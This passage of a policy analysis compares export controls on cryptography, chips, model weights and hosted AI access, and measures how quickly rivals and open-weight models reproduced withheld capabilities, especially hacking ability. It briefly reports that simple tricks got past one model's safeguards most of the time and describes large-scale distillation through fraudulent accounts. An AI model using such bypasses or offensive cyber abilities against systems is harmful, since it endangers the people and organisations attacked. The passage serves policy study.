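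Those quarrels also make it hard to credit CoCom with all of the Soviet lag in computing. The badly run Soviet economy would have wasted some of the machines even if it could have bought them freely. But the controls did make computers scarcer and more expensive, and pushed the Soviet Union into copying older Western designs. The members dissolved CoCom in March 1994 because they no longer agreed on an enemy. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, gave no member a veto over another's exports.

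Galeev and Sastry think the United States now has a harder task with China than CoCom had. CoCom's main members had joined before computing became a large industry, while the United States is trying to assemble a coalition midway through the competition. China can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals. It also sells technology to the world and recruits engineers from leading foreign firms. Galeev and Sastry recommend tracking chips after sale, which CoCom often failed to do with the machines it controlled.

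### AI chips

The US rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on 7 October 2022, as Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) notes. The US government has changed the rule's scope several times. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, while Chinese companies are finding workarounds.

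As in the Cold War, smugglers send chips through other countries, and sellers lie about who will use them. Other workarounds rely on modern ways of using computers. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a foreign data centre without importing any, or link together more of the weaker chips that it can buy legally. Galeev and Sastry also report that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, may have produced millions of restricted AI chips for the Chinese firm Huawei.

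The chip controls still have some effect, because a company that pays a smuggler gets fewer chips for its money. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after it unveiled Kimi K3, which is consistent with a shortage of computing power in China. But Moonshot still built K3, so the controls seem to have restricted how much computing Chinese companies can do more than whether they can produce a strong model.

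A government can also decide to allow sales it has been blocking. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. Chip controls may be easier to enforce than software controls, but a government can trade them away just as easily, and the manufacturer will always have an interest in asking it to relax them.

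### Model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added model weights to the Commerce Department's control list. The rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations), but exempted weights that the developer had published. A company would have needed a licence to send unpublished weights of these models to most countries.

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and was withdrawing all of it, including its limits on chip sales to most of the world. Officials said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with other countries.

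The control on model weights therefore never blocked an export. Even if it had survived, it would have done little to stop the leading American developers from giving their weights to foreigners, because they already kept them secret for commercial reasons. It would probably have mainly affected where a company could host its own models. The licence requirement would not have stopped thieves, though it might have encouraged better security.

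The rule also had a gap like the one that let *Applied Cryptography* leave the country as a book. It would not have covered a model once its developer posted it, so a developer would have needed a licence to share weights with one foreign partner but not to give them to everybody.

### Hosted access

A developer that keeps a model's weights in the country still sends the model's answers to users abroad. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that American export law already applies to those answers when they contain restricted technical information. The article describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about military equipment. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably need an export licence. The testers did not build anything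 to check whether the information was correct.

If a user in China asks an American model for restricted information, the developer is probably the exporter, since it decides who gets access. The developer would have trouble complying with export rules, because classifying technical information can take an expert hours and the answer may depend on the user's nationality, which people can lie about. Limits based on nationality, like those in the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models, raise the same problem. Just Security recommends concentrating on the most dangerous subjects and considering whether foreign models can supply the same help.

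Foreign models are also why hosted access can't restrict a capability for long. Someone a developer turns away can download a comparable open-weight model as soon as one exists, which Raschka and AISI estimate has recently taken about three to seven months. Developers can make distillation harder by limiting each customer's queries, but they can't stop competitors from training models without their help.

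Controlling one company's servers then no longer controls the capability. It is still useful to some extent, because most customers prefer a hosted service to running sixteen data-centre chips themselves, so monitoring can catch careless criminals who use whatever is convenient. A government could also ask cloud companies to check customers who rent large numbers of chips, but sixteen is a small order for a cloud company. Sastry and colleagues concede that controls on computing power can't reliably stop people from running a few copies of a small model with dangerous abilities, and the amount of hardware needed to run a given capability keeps falling.

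### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export controls, 23 of which concern AI. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The commerce ministry gave misuse as one reason for the controls, including the danger of systems that write and alter malicious software on their own.

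*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗 (South Reviews), describes draft rules under which a large model would need a licence if it used at least 10^26 computing operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. The draft also sets detailed thresholds for AI agents, such as the ability to coordinate 60 agents at once. Faster computers made the key-length limits of the 1990s outdated within a few years, and thresholds for agents could become outdated even sooner.

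The draft would not restrict ordinary hosted access, so foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A company would need permission to transfer ownership of a restricted technology abroad, license it to a foreign firm, or install an unpublished restricted model on a foreign customer's computers. China had already used another law to stop such a transfer. In April 2026 it blocked Meta from buying Manus, a company that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore, for a reported $2 billion or more.

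The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. 荣 lists four models that meet at least one of the tests:

| Model | Reason the draft could apply | Are the weights public? | Effect of the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | More than two trillion parameters | Yes | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | More than two trillion parameters | Yes, for the open version | Open version exempt |
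| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Among the top ten | Yes | Exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | More than two trillion parameters | No | Needs a licence for restricted transfers |

Under the exemption, China would restrict a closed model but not a similar open one, even though the open one gives foreigners more access. A company that disliked the licensing process could avoid it by publishing its model, if the government allowed it.

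That condition could be the important part. AsiaOne reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that some developers might need permission before they publish. Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. If China started reviewing weights before publication, it would have a form of control that American officials never secured over cryptography papers. Such reviews would also slow the supply of open models, which now gives people everywhere a substitute for American hosted ones.

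For now, exporters have to register certain transfers while the ministries consider comments on the draft, which were due by 15 November. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary carried by 上游新闻, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another large developer, had registered without difficulty. The draft is too recent to have had a restraining effect that outsiders can measure.

### Shrinking training runs

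The American weight rule, China's draft and a California safety law, SB 53, all set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Such a threshold works only if dangerous models need that much computing. In December 2026, Anthropic released figures suggesting that many of the best models don't.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for companies to pace AI development by agreeing on common limits, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited better algorithms for much of the progress and said outsiders had long overestimated the computing involved.

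Sastry and colleagues assume that an NVIDIA H100 chip performs about 300 trillion useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 25,000 chips would need about five months to perform 10^26 operations and 16 days to perform 10^25. A developer could also perform 10^25 operations in five months with 2,500 chips, which are much easier to hide or smuggle than 25,000.

Anthropic has responded by recommending a lower threshold for regulating large developers. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the company had proposed 10^25 operations since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also warned that regulators should consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, not just the size of a training run.

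A lower threshold would cover more models, but it would need to keep falling as methods improve, and each reduction would bring in more companies. In late November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations was about 100 times below the leading models and would raise costs for smaller developers, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. Four days later, Anthropic published figures showing a much smaller gap for most of its own recent models. Sacks could still be right about smaller developers.

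Kaplan's figures also cast doubt on whether AI has any single measure that is as simple to regulate as key length was. Pachocki had suggested pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, which is normally a sign of a stronger model, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

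The disclosure worried people who want countries to agree on limits and verify them by monitoring computing power. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for such agreements because dangerous models might soon be trained on unmonitored clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones could have used more computing power. He guessed that Fable 5 had needed about 3 × 10^26 operations and that a developer with the latest methods would still need about 10^26 to match it. Anthropic has not published a figure for Fable 5.

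In 2024, Sastry and colleagues predicted that any given level of ability would take less computing every year, while the most capable models would keep needing more. On that view, hardware controls can preserve a lead at the frontier but can't permanently stop older capabilities from spreading. The second prediction looks less certain now that Anthropic has advanced the frontier with fairly small training runs.

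Even so, the final training run is only part of what a developer spends on computing, because researchers also run many experiments to find methods that make that run cheaper. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as depending on research labour and on experimental computing raised to the power 0.45. In this model, halving a company's experimental computing would slow its progress by about 27 per cent if its labour stayed the same. The exponent is an assumption, but the argument is a reason for regulators to look at a company's total stock of chips instead of its largest run. Looking at total stock doesn't help much against a developer who copies the methods from a published paper.

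### Who would hold the control

Scarcity makes hardware easier to govern and gives more power to whoever governs it. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in 2023 that tight limits on building and sharing large models would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. Sastry and colleagues also warn that companies could use safety rules to shut out competitors, and that a government could use its control of computing to suppress dissent. Someone who meant harm could also gain control of a system for switching off chips remotely.

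A worry about hosted access is that developers will decide who deserves a powerful tool while also selling it. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) supports giving academics special access to private models but warns that this could entrench existing inequalities among researchers. A university with good contacts might get access while an equally capable one does not. Security researchers could face the same problem if a developer offers hacking abilities only to its chosen partners.

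Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, just as governments tell shops not to sell alcohol to children. He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power evenly. Giving everybody handcuffs would not give everybody the power to arrest people, and an employee who downloads a workplace surveillance program can't use it on the boss. People who download a model can use it as they like but gain no say over how anyone else uses it.

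That reply is persuasive for surveillance tools, which help people who already have authority. It is less persuasive for encryption or tools that find software flaws, which ordinary people can use to protect themselves without anyone's permission. PGP was valuable to dissidents because no company or government could cut them off from it. Outside rules for access would help only if the body that wrote them were more trustworthy than the developer and users could appeal.

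Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting controls to industrial quantities of computing, building in legal safeguards and regularly reviewing the list of controlled technology. However, review can't make a control point permanent. Most of the control points in the table either failed quickly or lasted by restricting less than officials originally wanted.

| Control point | What it held back | For how long | What ended or weakened it |
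|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography papers and patents | The RSA paper, a few inventions and at least one later paper | Usually weeks or months; voluntary review began in 1981 | Publicity, a leak and researchers who did not need the NSA's approval |
| Exported software | Strong keys in ordinary browsers abroad | About five years | Internet commerce, pressure from Congress and foreign products |
| Clipper chip and key escrow | Very little | 1993 to 1998, in several versions | Buyers could get encryption without escrow |
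| Telephone carriers | Networks that police could not tap | Since 1994 | Still in force, but encrypted apps hide the contents of messages |
| Remaining encryption rules | Some sales to governments and embargoed countries | Since 2000 | Still in force, with fewer duties since 2021 |
| CoCom's list of machinery | Advanced machines and computers for the Soviet bloc | 45 years | Smuggling weakened it; the end of the Cold War ended it |
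| AI chips | Some of China's supply of advanced chips | Since October 2022 | Still in force, but weakened by smuggling, rented chips and approved sales |
| US listing of model weights | Nothing | January to May 2025 | A new administration withdrew it before companies had to comply |
| Hosted access | Unsupervised use of the best closed models | Recently about three to seven months | Comparable open-weight models |
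| China's draft list | Nothing measurable yet | Registration since October 2026 | Not final; exempts technology that is already public |

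## How quickly and cheaply withheld work has been reproduced

Supporters of the three views disagree first about how long rivals take to reproduce withheld work. Those who think controls fail expect it to happen almost at once. Those who value delay expect it to take months or years, long enough to be useful, and those who want to control chips expect the time to depend on how much hardware a rival needs. Each group can find support in the record, because reproduction has taken anywhere from 16 days to 16 years.

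### Two secrets in cryptography

In January 1970 James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, showed that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key. He had read a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories about a scheme for private phone calls, in which the person receiving the call put noise on the line and subtracted it at his end. Ellis proved that something similar was possible for written messages but couldn't find a practical way to do it.

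Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who joined GCHQ in September 1973, heard about the problem from a colleague and solved it in an evening. His method, essentially what is now called RSA, relied on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. A few weeks later Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found the method now called Diffie-Hellman.

Academics caught up without knowing anyone was ahead. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography and their own method in November 1976, and three researchers at MIT devised RSA the following spring. GCHQ had been almost seven years ahead on the idea, but only about three on the methods that made it usable. GCHQ made little use of its lead, partly because the calculations were slow on computers of the time, and did not reveal the work until December 1997.

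IBM and the NSA kept a different discovery secret for much longer. By 1974 IBM's designers of DES had found the cipher attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets someone to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a fixed way, then compares the results. In a weak cipher, certain differences appear in the output more often than chance would produce, and the attacker can use these patterns to work out parts of the key. IBM arranged the tables inside DES to suppress these patterns. The NSA, which apparently already knew of the attack, wanted the reasons for the design kept secret, and IBM agreed.

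Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, rediscovered differential cryptanalysis and published it in 1990, 16 years after IBM had found it. They used it to break several ciphers, including FEAL, which the Japanese telephone company NTT had introduced only three years earlier. DES held up well, since even their improved attack needed 2^47 chosen messages, far more than a real user would encrypt for an attacker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed that his team had known about the technique all along. Until 1990 a designer who didn't know the technique could build a weak cipher without realising it, which was an advantage for the NSA and a danger to the cipher's users.

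Neither discovery needed much money or equipment. One secret probably lasted much longer than the other because fewer people were looking for it, rather than because it cost more to find. Computer networks were spreading in the 1970s and needed a way to exchange keys, so several researchers were working on the problem, including Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley. Few academics were trying to break modern ciphers, and the main American conference on the subject did not begin until 1981.

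GCHQ also kept the existence of its discovery secret. AI developers usually announce a model even when they withhold it, so rivals learn that the capability is possible and worth paying for. AI secrets should therefore not last as long as cryptographic ones, except where rebuilding is expensive.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and o1

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but did not release the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, until November. By then students had rebuilt it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's account of the staged release, describes two replications. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published theirs in August, partly to show that replication was feasible.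 They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing.

The full model therefore had a head start of about six months from its announcement, although OpenAI withheld it for nine. OpenAI was worried about misuse by people other than the students. Its staff monitored public forums and found that people who discussed using GPT-2 for spam or propaganda showed little technical understanding. The company had no comparable information about governments and organised criminals, who could more easily have afforded to replicate the model. In November Solaiman and colleagues conceded that "motivated actors can still replicate results" whether or not OpenAI published.

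The wait for a reproduction of GPT-3 was much longer. OpenAI described the model in May 2020 and offered only hosted access to it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and the cloud company Lambda estimated that a single training run would cost $4.6 million. Leahy and other volunteers formed EleutherAI that summer to build an open version. By February 2022 their largest model had 20 billion parameters.

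Richer organisations matched GPT-3's size first. Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced a model that large after about a year but did not release the weights. Meta gave researchers the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model in May 2022. In July, an international research group called BigScience let anyone download its 176-billion-parameter model, BLOOM, which had trained for almost four months on a French state supercomputer with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. So a comparable model took two years to reach researchers outside the large companies, and a little longer to reach everyone else. BLOOM was weaker than GPT-3 on many English tests, and OpenAI was by then selling improved versions of GPT-3.

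The next famous reproduction was much faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Customers could use o1, but OpenAI hid most of its reasoning and did not explain how it had trained the model. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model of similar ability, along with its weights and a paper describing the method. Raschka puts the gap at 130 days. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, lists an analysis of how R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

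DeepSeek later reported that the reasoning training had cost $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the base model, V3, which it had released in December 2024. Both figures include only the rental price of the chips, not salaries or failed experiments. DeepSeek could follow o1 so quickly because it had a strong base model ready and needed only the last, cheap stage. Estimates of a rival's costs should therefore account for what it has already built, since the price of starting from nothing can be far higher than what the rival will spend.

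### How far behind open-weight models are now

Researchers can now measure more systematically how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. They give both kinds the same tests, find the first closed model that did as well as the best open one, and count the months between their releases.

In July 2026 AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website. Eighteen tasks were suited to a technically minded beginner, 25 to someone with one to three years' experience in computer security, 19 to someone with three to ten years, and eight to an expert with more than ten. The models got five attempts at each task, each of up to 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai had released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months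 older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The testers also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it handled long tasks badly. The networks had no active defenders, so the results are useful for comparing models but don't show how any of them would do against a well-protected company.

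The open models came later but were cheaper to run, so an attacker who can wait five months may prefer one. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro's run was cheap partly because it did not get as far as the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. But on tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

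The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, got a result close to AISI's for GLM-5.2. CAISI found that the model matched Opus 4.6 at hacking but overall matched only GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The table gives the main recent measurements.

| Who measured, and when | What the tests covered | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
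| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
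| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

Open models are further behind at hacking in Epoch AI's October figure than in the July one, but much of the difference comes from when the researchers stopped counting. The best open model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) is Z.ai's next release, GLM-5.3. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give it 160 points on Epoch AI's hacking index, between GPT-5.4 (March, 157 points) and GPT-5.5 (April, 162 points). They warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

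Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If it kept to that schedule, the two closed models were about six and four months old when outsiders could first download GLM-5.3, and seven weeks older when Epoch AI published its figure. Raschka distinguishes the lag on the day of release from the lag at a later date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November, but 93 days behind a month later because no better open model had replaced it. For a defender, the lag on the day of release measures how long the last head start lasted.

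Even that count can be too short, because it begins when a closed model goes on sale, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can train them on questions that resemble the published ones.

The difference in ability that a lag in months represents also depends on how fast the leading models are improving. In February 2026, researchers at AISI estimated the longest hacking job a leading model could finish four times out of five, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle jobs a little over half as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind about a third as long. The leaders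 have since improved faster than this trend, so the same lag may now leave a bigger difference.

GLM-5.3 caught up with Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at turning them into working attacks, according to Z.ai's own results, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on the test of finding flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. On the test of turning flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.

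Researchers at Anthropic nevertheless treated GLM-5.3 as the end of the head start that began in April, when the company offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in September that similarly capable models "have now arrived". Epoch AI's index still put GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, so the match may not be exact. The safeguards differed more, as simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while they failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

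### Why rival closed models can arrive sooner

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. AISI reported in May that both models had far exceeded its trend. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. No earlier model in AISI's published tests had come close to that.

Training a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement. The two companies were working in parallel, with similar budgets and the same published research. Anthropic also said that Mythos Preview's hacking skill had come from general improvement in programming and reasoning, not from training specifically to hack. Every leading developer was pursuing the same improvement. Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group had repeated GCHQ's work independently for much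 the same reason, since the problem was ready to be solved.

GPT-5.5 only partly substituted for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. ExploitBench, the test on which GLM-5.3 later lagged, requires a model to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. Mythos Preview gained full control using at least 16 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so with at most two. Anthropic was therefore 16 days ahead of OpenAI in general hacking and further ahead in building attacks.

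The 16 days are the time it took a rival to offer hosted access to a similar model, whereas the five months are the time it took an open-weight model to appear. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 only as a hosted model, so its release did not give anyone an uncontrolled copy. But from then on, withholding Mythos Preview protected people only as well as OpenAI's safeguards did. A developer that withholds a model on its own can guarantee a delay only until its closest rival sells something nearly as good.

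### Small models and the flaws Mythos found

Stanislav Fort doubts that Anthropic had as much to withhold as it suggested. He has a commercial reason to doubt it, because he works at AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described several flaws that the model had found in well-known software. To test his view in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the code containing some of those flaws to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight.

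One flaw, a 17-year-old mistake in the operating system FreeBSD, let a program copy more data into a block of memory than it could hold, which an attacker could use to take over the machine. All eight models that Fort tried found it. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, was much harder to find because it depended on a counter growing so large that it wrapped round to the beginning. One small open model, GPT-OSS-120b, explained this flaw completely, and Kimi K2 explained most of it. The others missed part or all of it, and one classified the code as sound.

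One obvious objection is that Fort gave the models the relevant code. Mythos Preview started with a whole program and a short instruction to find a vulnerability, whereas the small models saw one function with an explanation of where its data came from. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt even told them to consider the counter wrapping round. Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, came closer to the original conditions by giving several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the two flaws and asking them to look for vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

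Fort acknowledges that he isolated the code. He argues that a well-designed system would do this automatically, by cutting a large program into pieces and showing each piece to a cheap model. That would substitute for a frontier model if the cheap models could reliably tell which pieces were safe, but most of them could not. After a reader raised this point, Fort showed each model a repaired version of the FreeBSD function three times. GPT-OSS-120b correctly judged it safe every time, but most of the others reported a flaw that was no longer there, and three of them did so in all three runs.

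False alarms create a lot of work when the search is wide. If a program has 10,000 functions and one serious flaw, a model that wrongly flags a tenth of the safe functions will produce about 1,000 false reports along with the real one, and someone has to check them all. A company with good engineers can automate some of that checking, and AISLE has reported over 180 confirmed flaws in real software using a mixture of models. But that ability comes from the system built around the models, which an attacker would also have to build.

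The small models Fort tested also had trouble with the attack itself. The FreeBSD flaw let an attacker send only about 300 bytes at a time, and the full attack needed over 1,000, so Mythos Preview had split it across 15 requests. None of the small models produced this solution, although several gave other plans that Fort found plausible but did not test.

The test shows that analysing a suspicious piece of code was already cheap and widely available in April 2026, so restricting Mythos Preview could not prevent it. The restriction could delay the spread of the ability to find the right piece of code unaided and turn the flaw into an attack. In August, GLM-5.3 had not fully matched Mythos Preview at turning flaws into attacks.

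### What distillation contributes

Distillation may partly explain how quickly open-weight developers catch up. They still need a good base model and the chips to train it, but answers from a stronger model can replace many of the experiments and much of the expert labour used to teach the stronger model to solve problems.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 compares two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. DeepSeek trained one copy by trial and error, rewarding correct answers, and another on about 800,000 examples that it had produced mostly with R1. On a difficult American school mathematics competition, the first copy solved 47 per cent of the problems and the second 72.6 per cent. This shows how well training on another model's output can work, but R1 was DeepSeek's own model, so the result is not evidence that anyone has used the technique on a competitor's model.

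Whether Chinese developers owe their recent progress to American models is harder to establish. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Distilling a commercial model usually breaks the seller's terms of service, but it is not necessarily illegal. Resemblance between two models is weak evidence of distillation, because the web contains a lot of text that American models wrote. DeepSeek has given this explanation for traces of OpenAI's output in its base model, and denies that it distilled on purpose.

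Companies that sell access to their models have better evidence of distillation than outsiders because they can see who is querying the models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If that is right, distillation was happening on a large scale, but the number of exchanges does not measure how much they improved the resulting models or how much development time they saved.

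noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Those gains could have come from training on another model's answers, from Z.ai's own trial-and-error training of the kind DeepSeek used for R1, or from both, since each happens during post-training.

If a developer withholds a model completely, rivals can't distill it by training on its answers. Few outsiders could have distilled Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave access only to chosen partners. But anyone could buy access to GPT-5.5 from late April. A rival that relies on distillation can start as soon as any leading developer sells a comparable model, even if the others withhold theirs.

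### Estimating the wait from a rival's budget

A simple formula connects the cost of a capability to the head start. Suppose the first developer spends C dollars to build a model, and the cost of building an equivalent then falls by a factor of r every year, as chips and methods improve. After t years an equivalent costs C divided by r^t. A rival with a budget of B dollars can afford it once that figure has fallen to B, which happens when

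t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a model that cost $100 million, and suppose that costs fall sixfold a year. For a rival with $30 million, ln(100/30) is 1.20 and ln(6) is 1.79, so t is 0.67 years, or about eight months. A rival with $1 million has to wait about 2.6 years.

Both inputs are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on r. The cost of reproducing GPT-2 provides one check. The Brown students spent about $50,000 in 2019. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, trained a model of the same size and similar quality in a day on eight rented chips, for $672. The cost had fallen by a factor of 74 in just under five years, or a factor of about 2.4 a year.

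The computing needed to match a given capability may have fallen faster in more recent models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.3 × 10^25 computing operations to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, released nine months later, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's general index with an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 operations, about an eighth as many. At that pace, the computing required would fall about fifteenfold in a year. That figure is probably too high for a general rule, because it comes from one pair of models from different companies and DeepSeek may have benefited from distillation.

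| Rival's budget | Wait if costs fall 2.4-fold a year | Wait if costs fall sixfold a year | Wait if costs fall fifteenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 1.4 years | 8 months | 5 months |
| $10 million | 2.6 years | 1.3 years | 10 months |
| $1 million | 5.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |

The formula assumes that costs fall at a steady rate and that rivals benefit from better methods as soon as anyone else does. If the leading developers keep their best methods secret, r will be lower for everyone else. The formula also assumes that a rival can hire capable people and can buy chips at the ordinary price, which export controls are meant to prevent. Training and testing the model add to the wait. Distillation, a leak or a suitable base model, such as DeepSeek had in V3, would shorten it.

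The formula gives no wait for a rival whose budget is at least C, which was roughly OpenAI's position in April 2026. Hardly anyone with $1 million will wait 2.6 years to train their own model. In the sixfold column, a developer with $30 million can build an equivalent after eight months. If it publishes the weights, everyone with less money gets the model then too, and the person with $1 million has saved almost two years. After that they need only pay to run it, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year. How long a head start over the general public lasts therefore depends mostly on the richest developer willing to publish.

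## What defenders did with the time they were given

Anthropic gave defenders a head start by withholding Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If GLM-5.3 ended that head start in late August, defenders had a little under five months. How much that time helped depends largely on what they repaired.

The encryption controls are a poor guide here because encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A customer in Paris who couldn't get a 128-bit browser gained nothing from the delay, and a bank that got strong encryption early did nothing for people who banked elsewhere. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers who exploit them and programmers who repair them. If Mozilla uses such a model to repair its Firefox browser, everyone who runs the browser is safer, including people who never get access to the model.

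*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. It compares the model with fuzzers, which feed random input to a program until it crashes. People once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, but defenders now rely on them. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, expect language models to favour defenders in the long run too, but warn that attackers could gain more at first if developers release the models carelessly.

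### Project Glasswing

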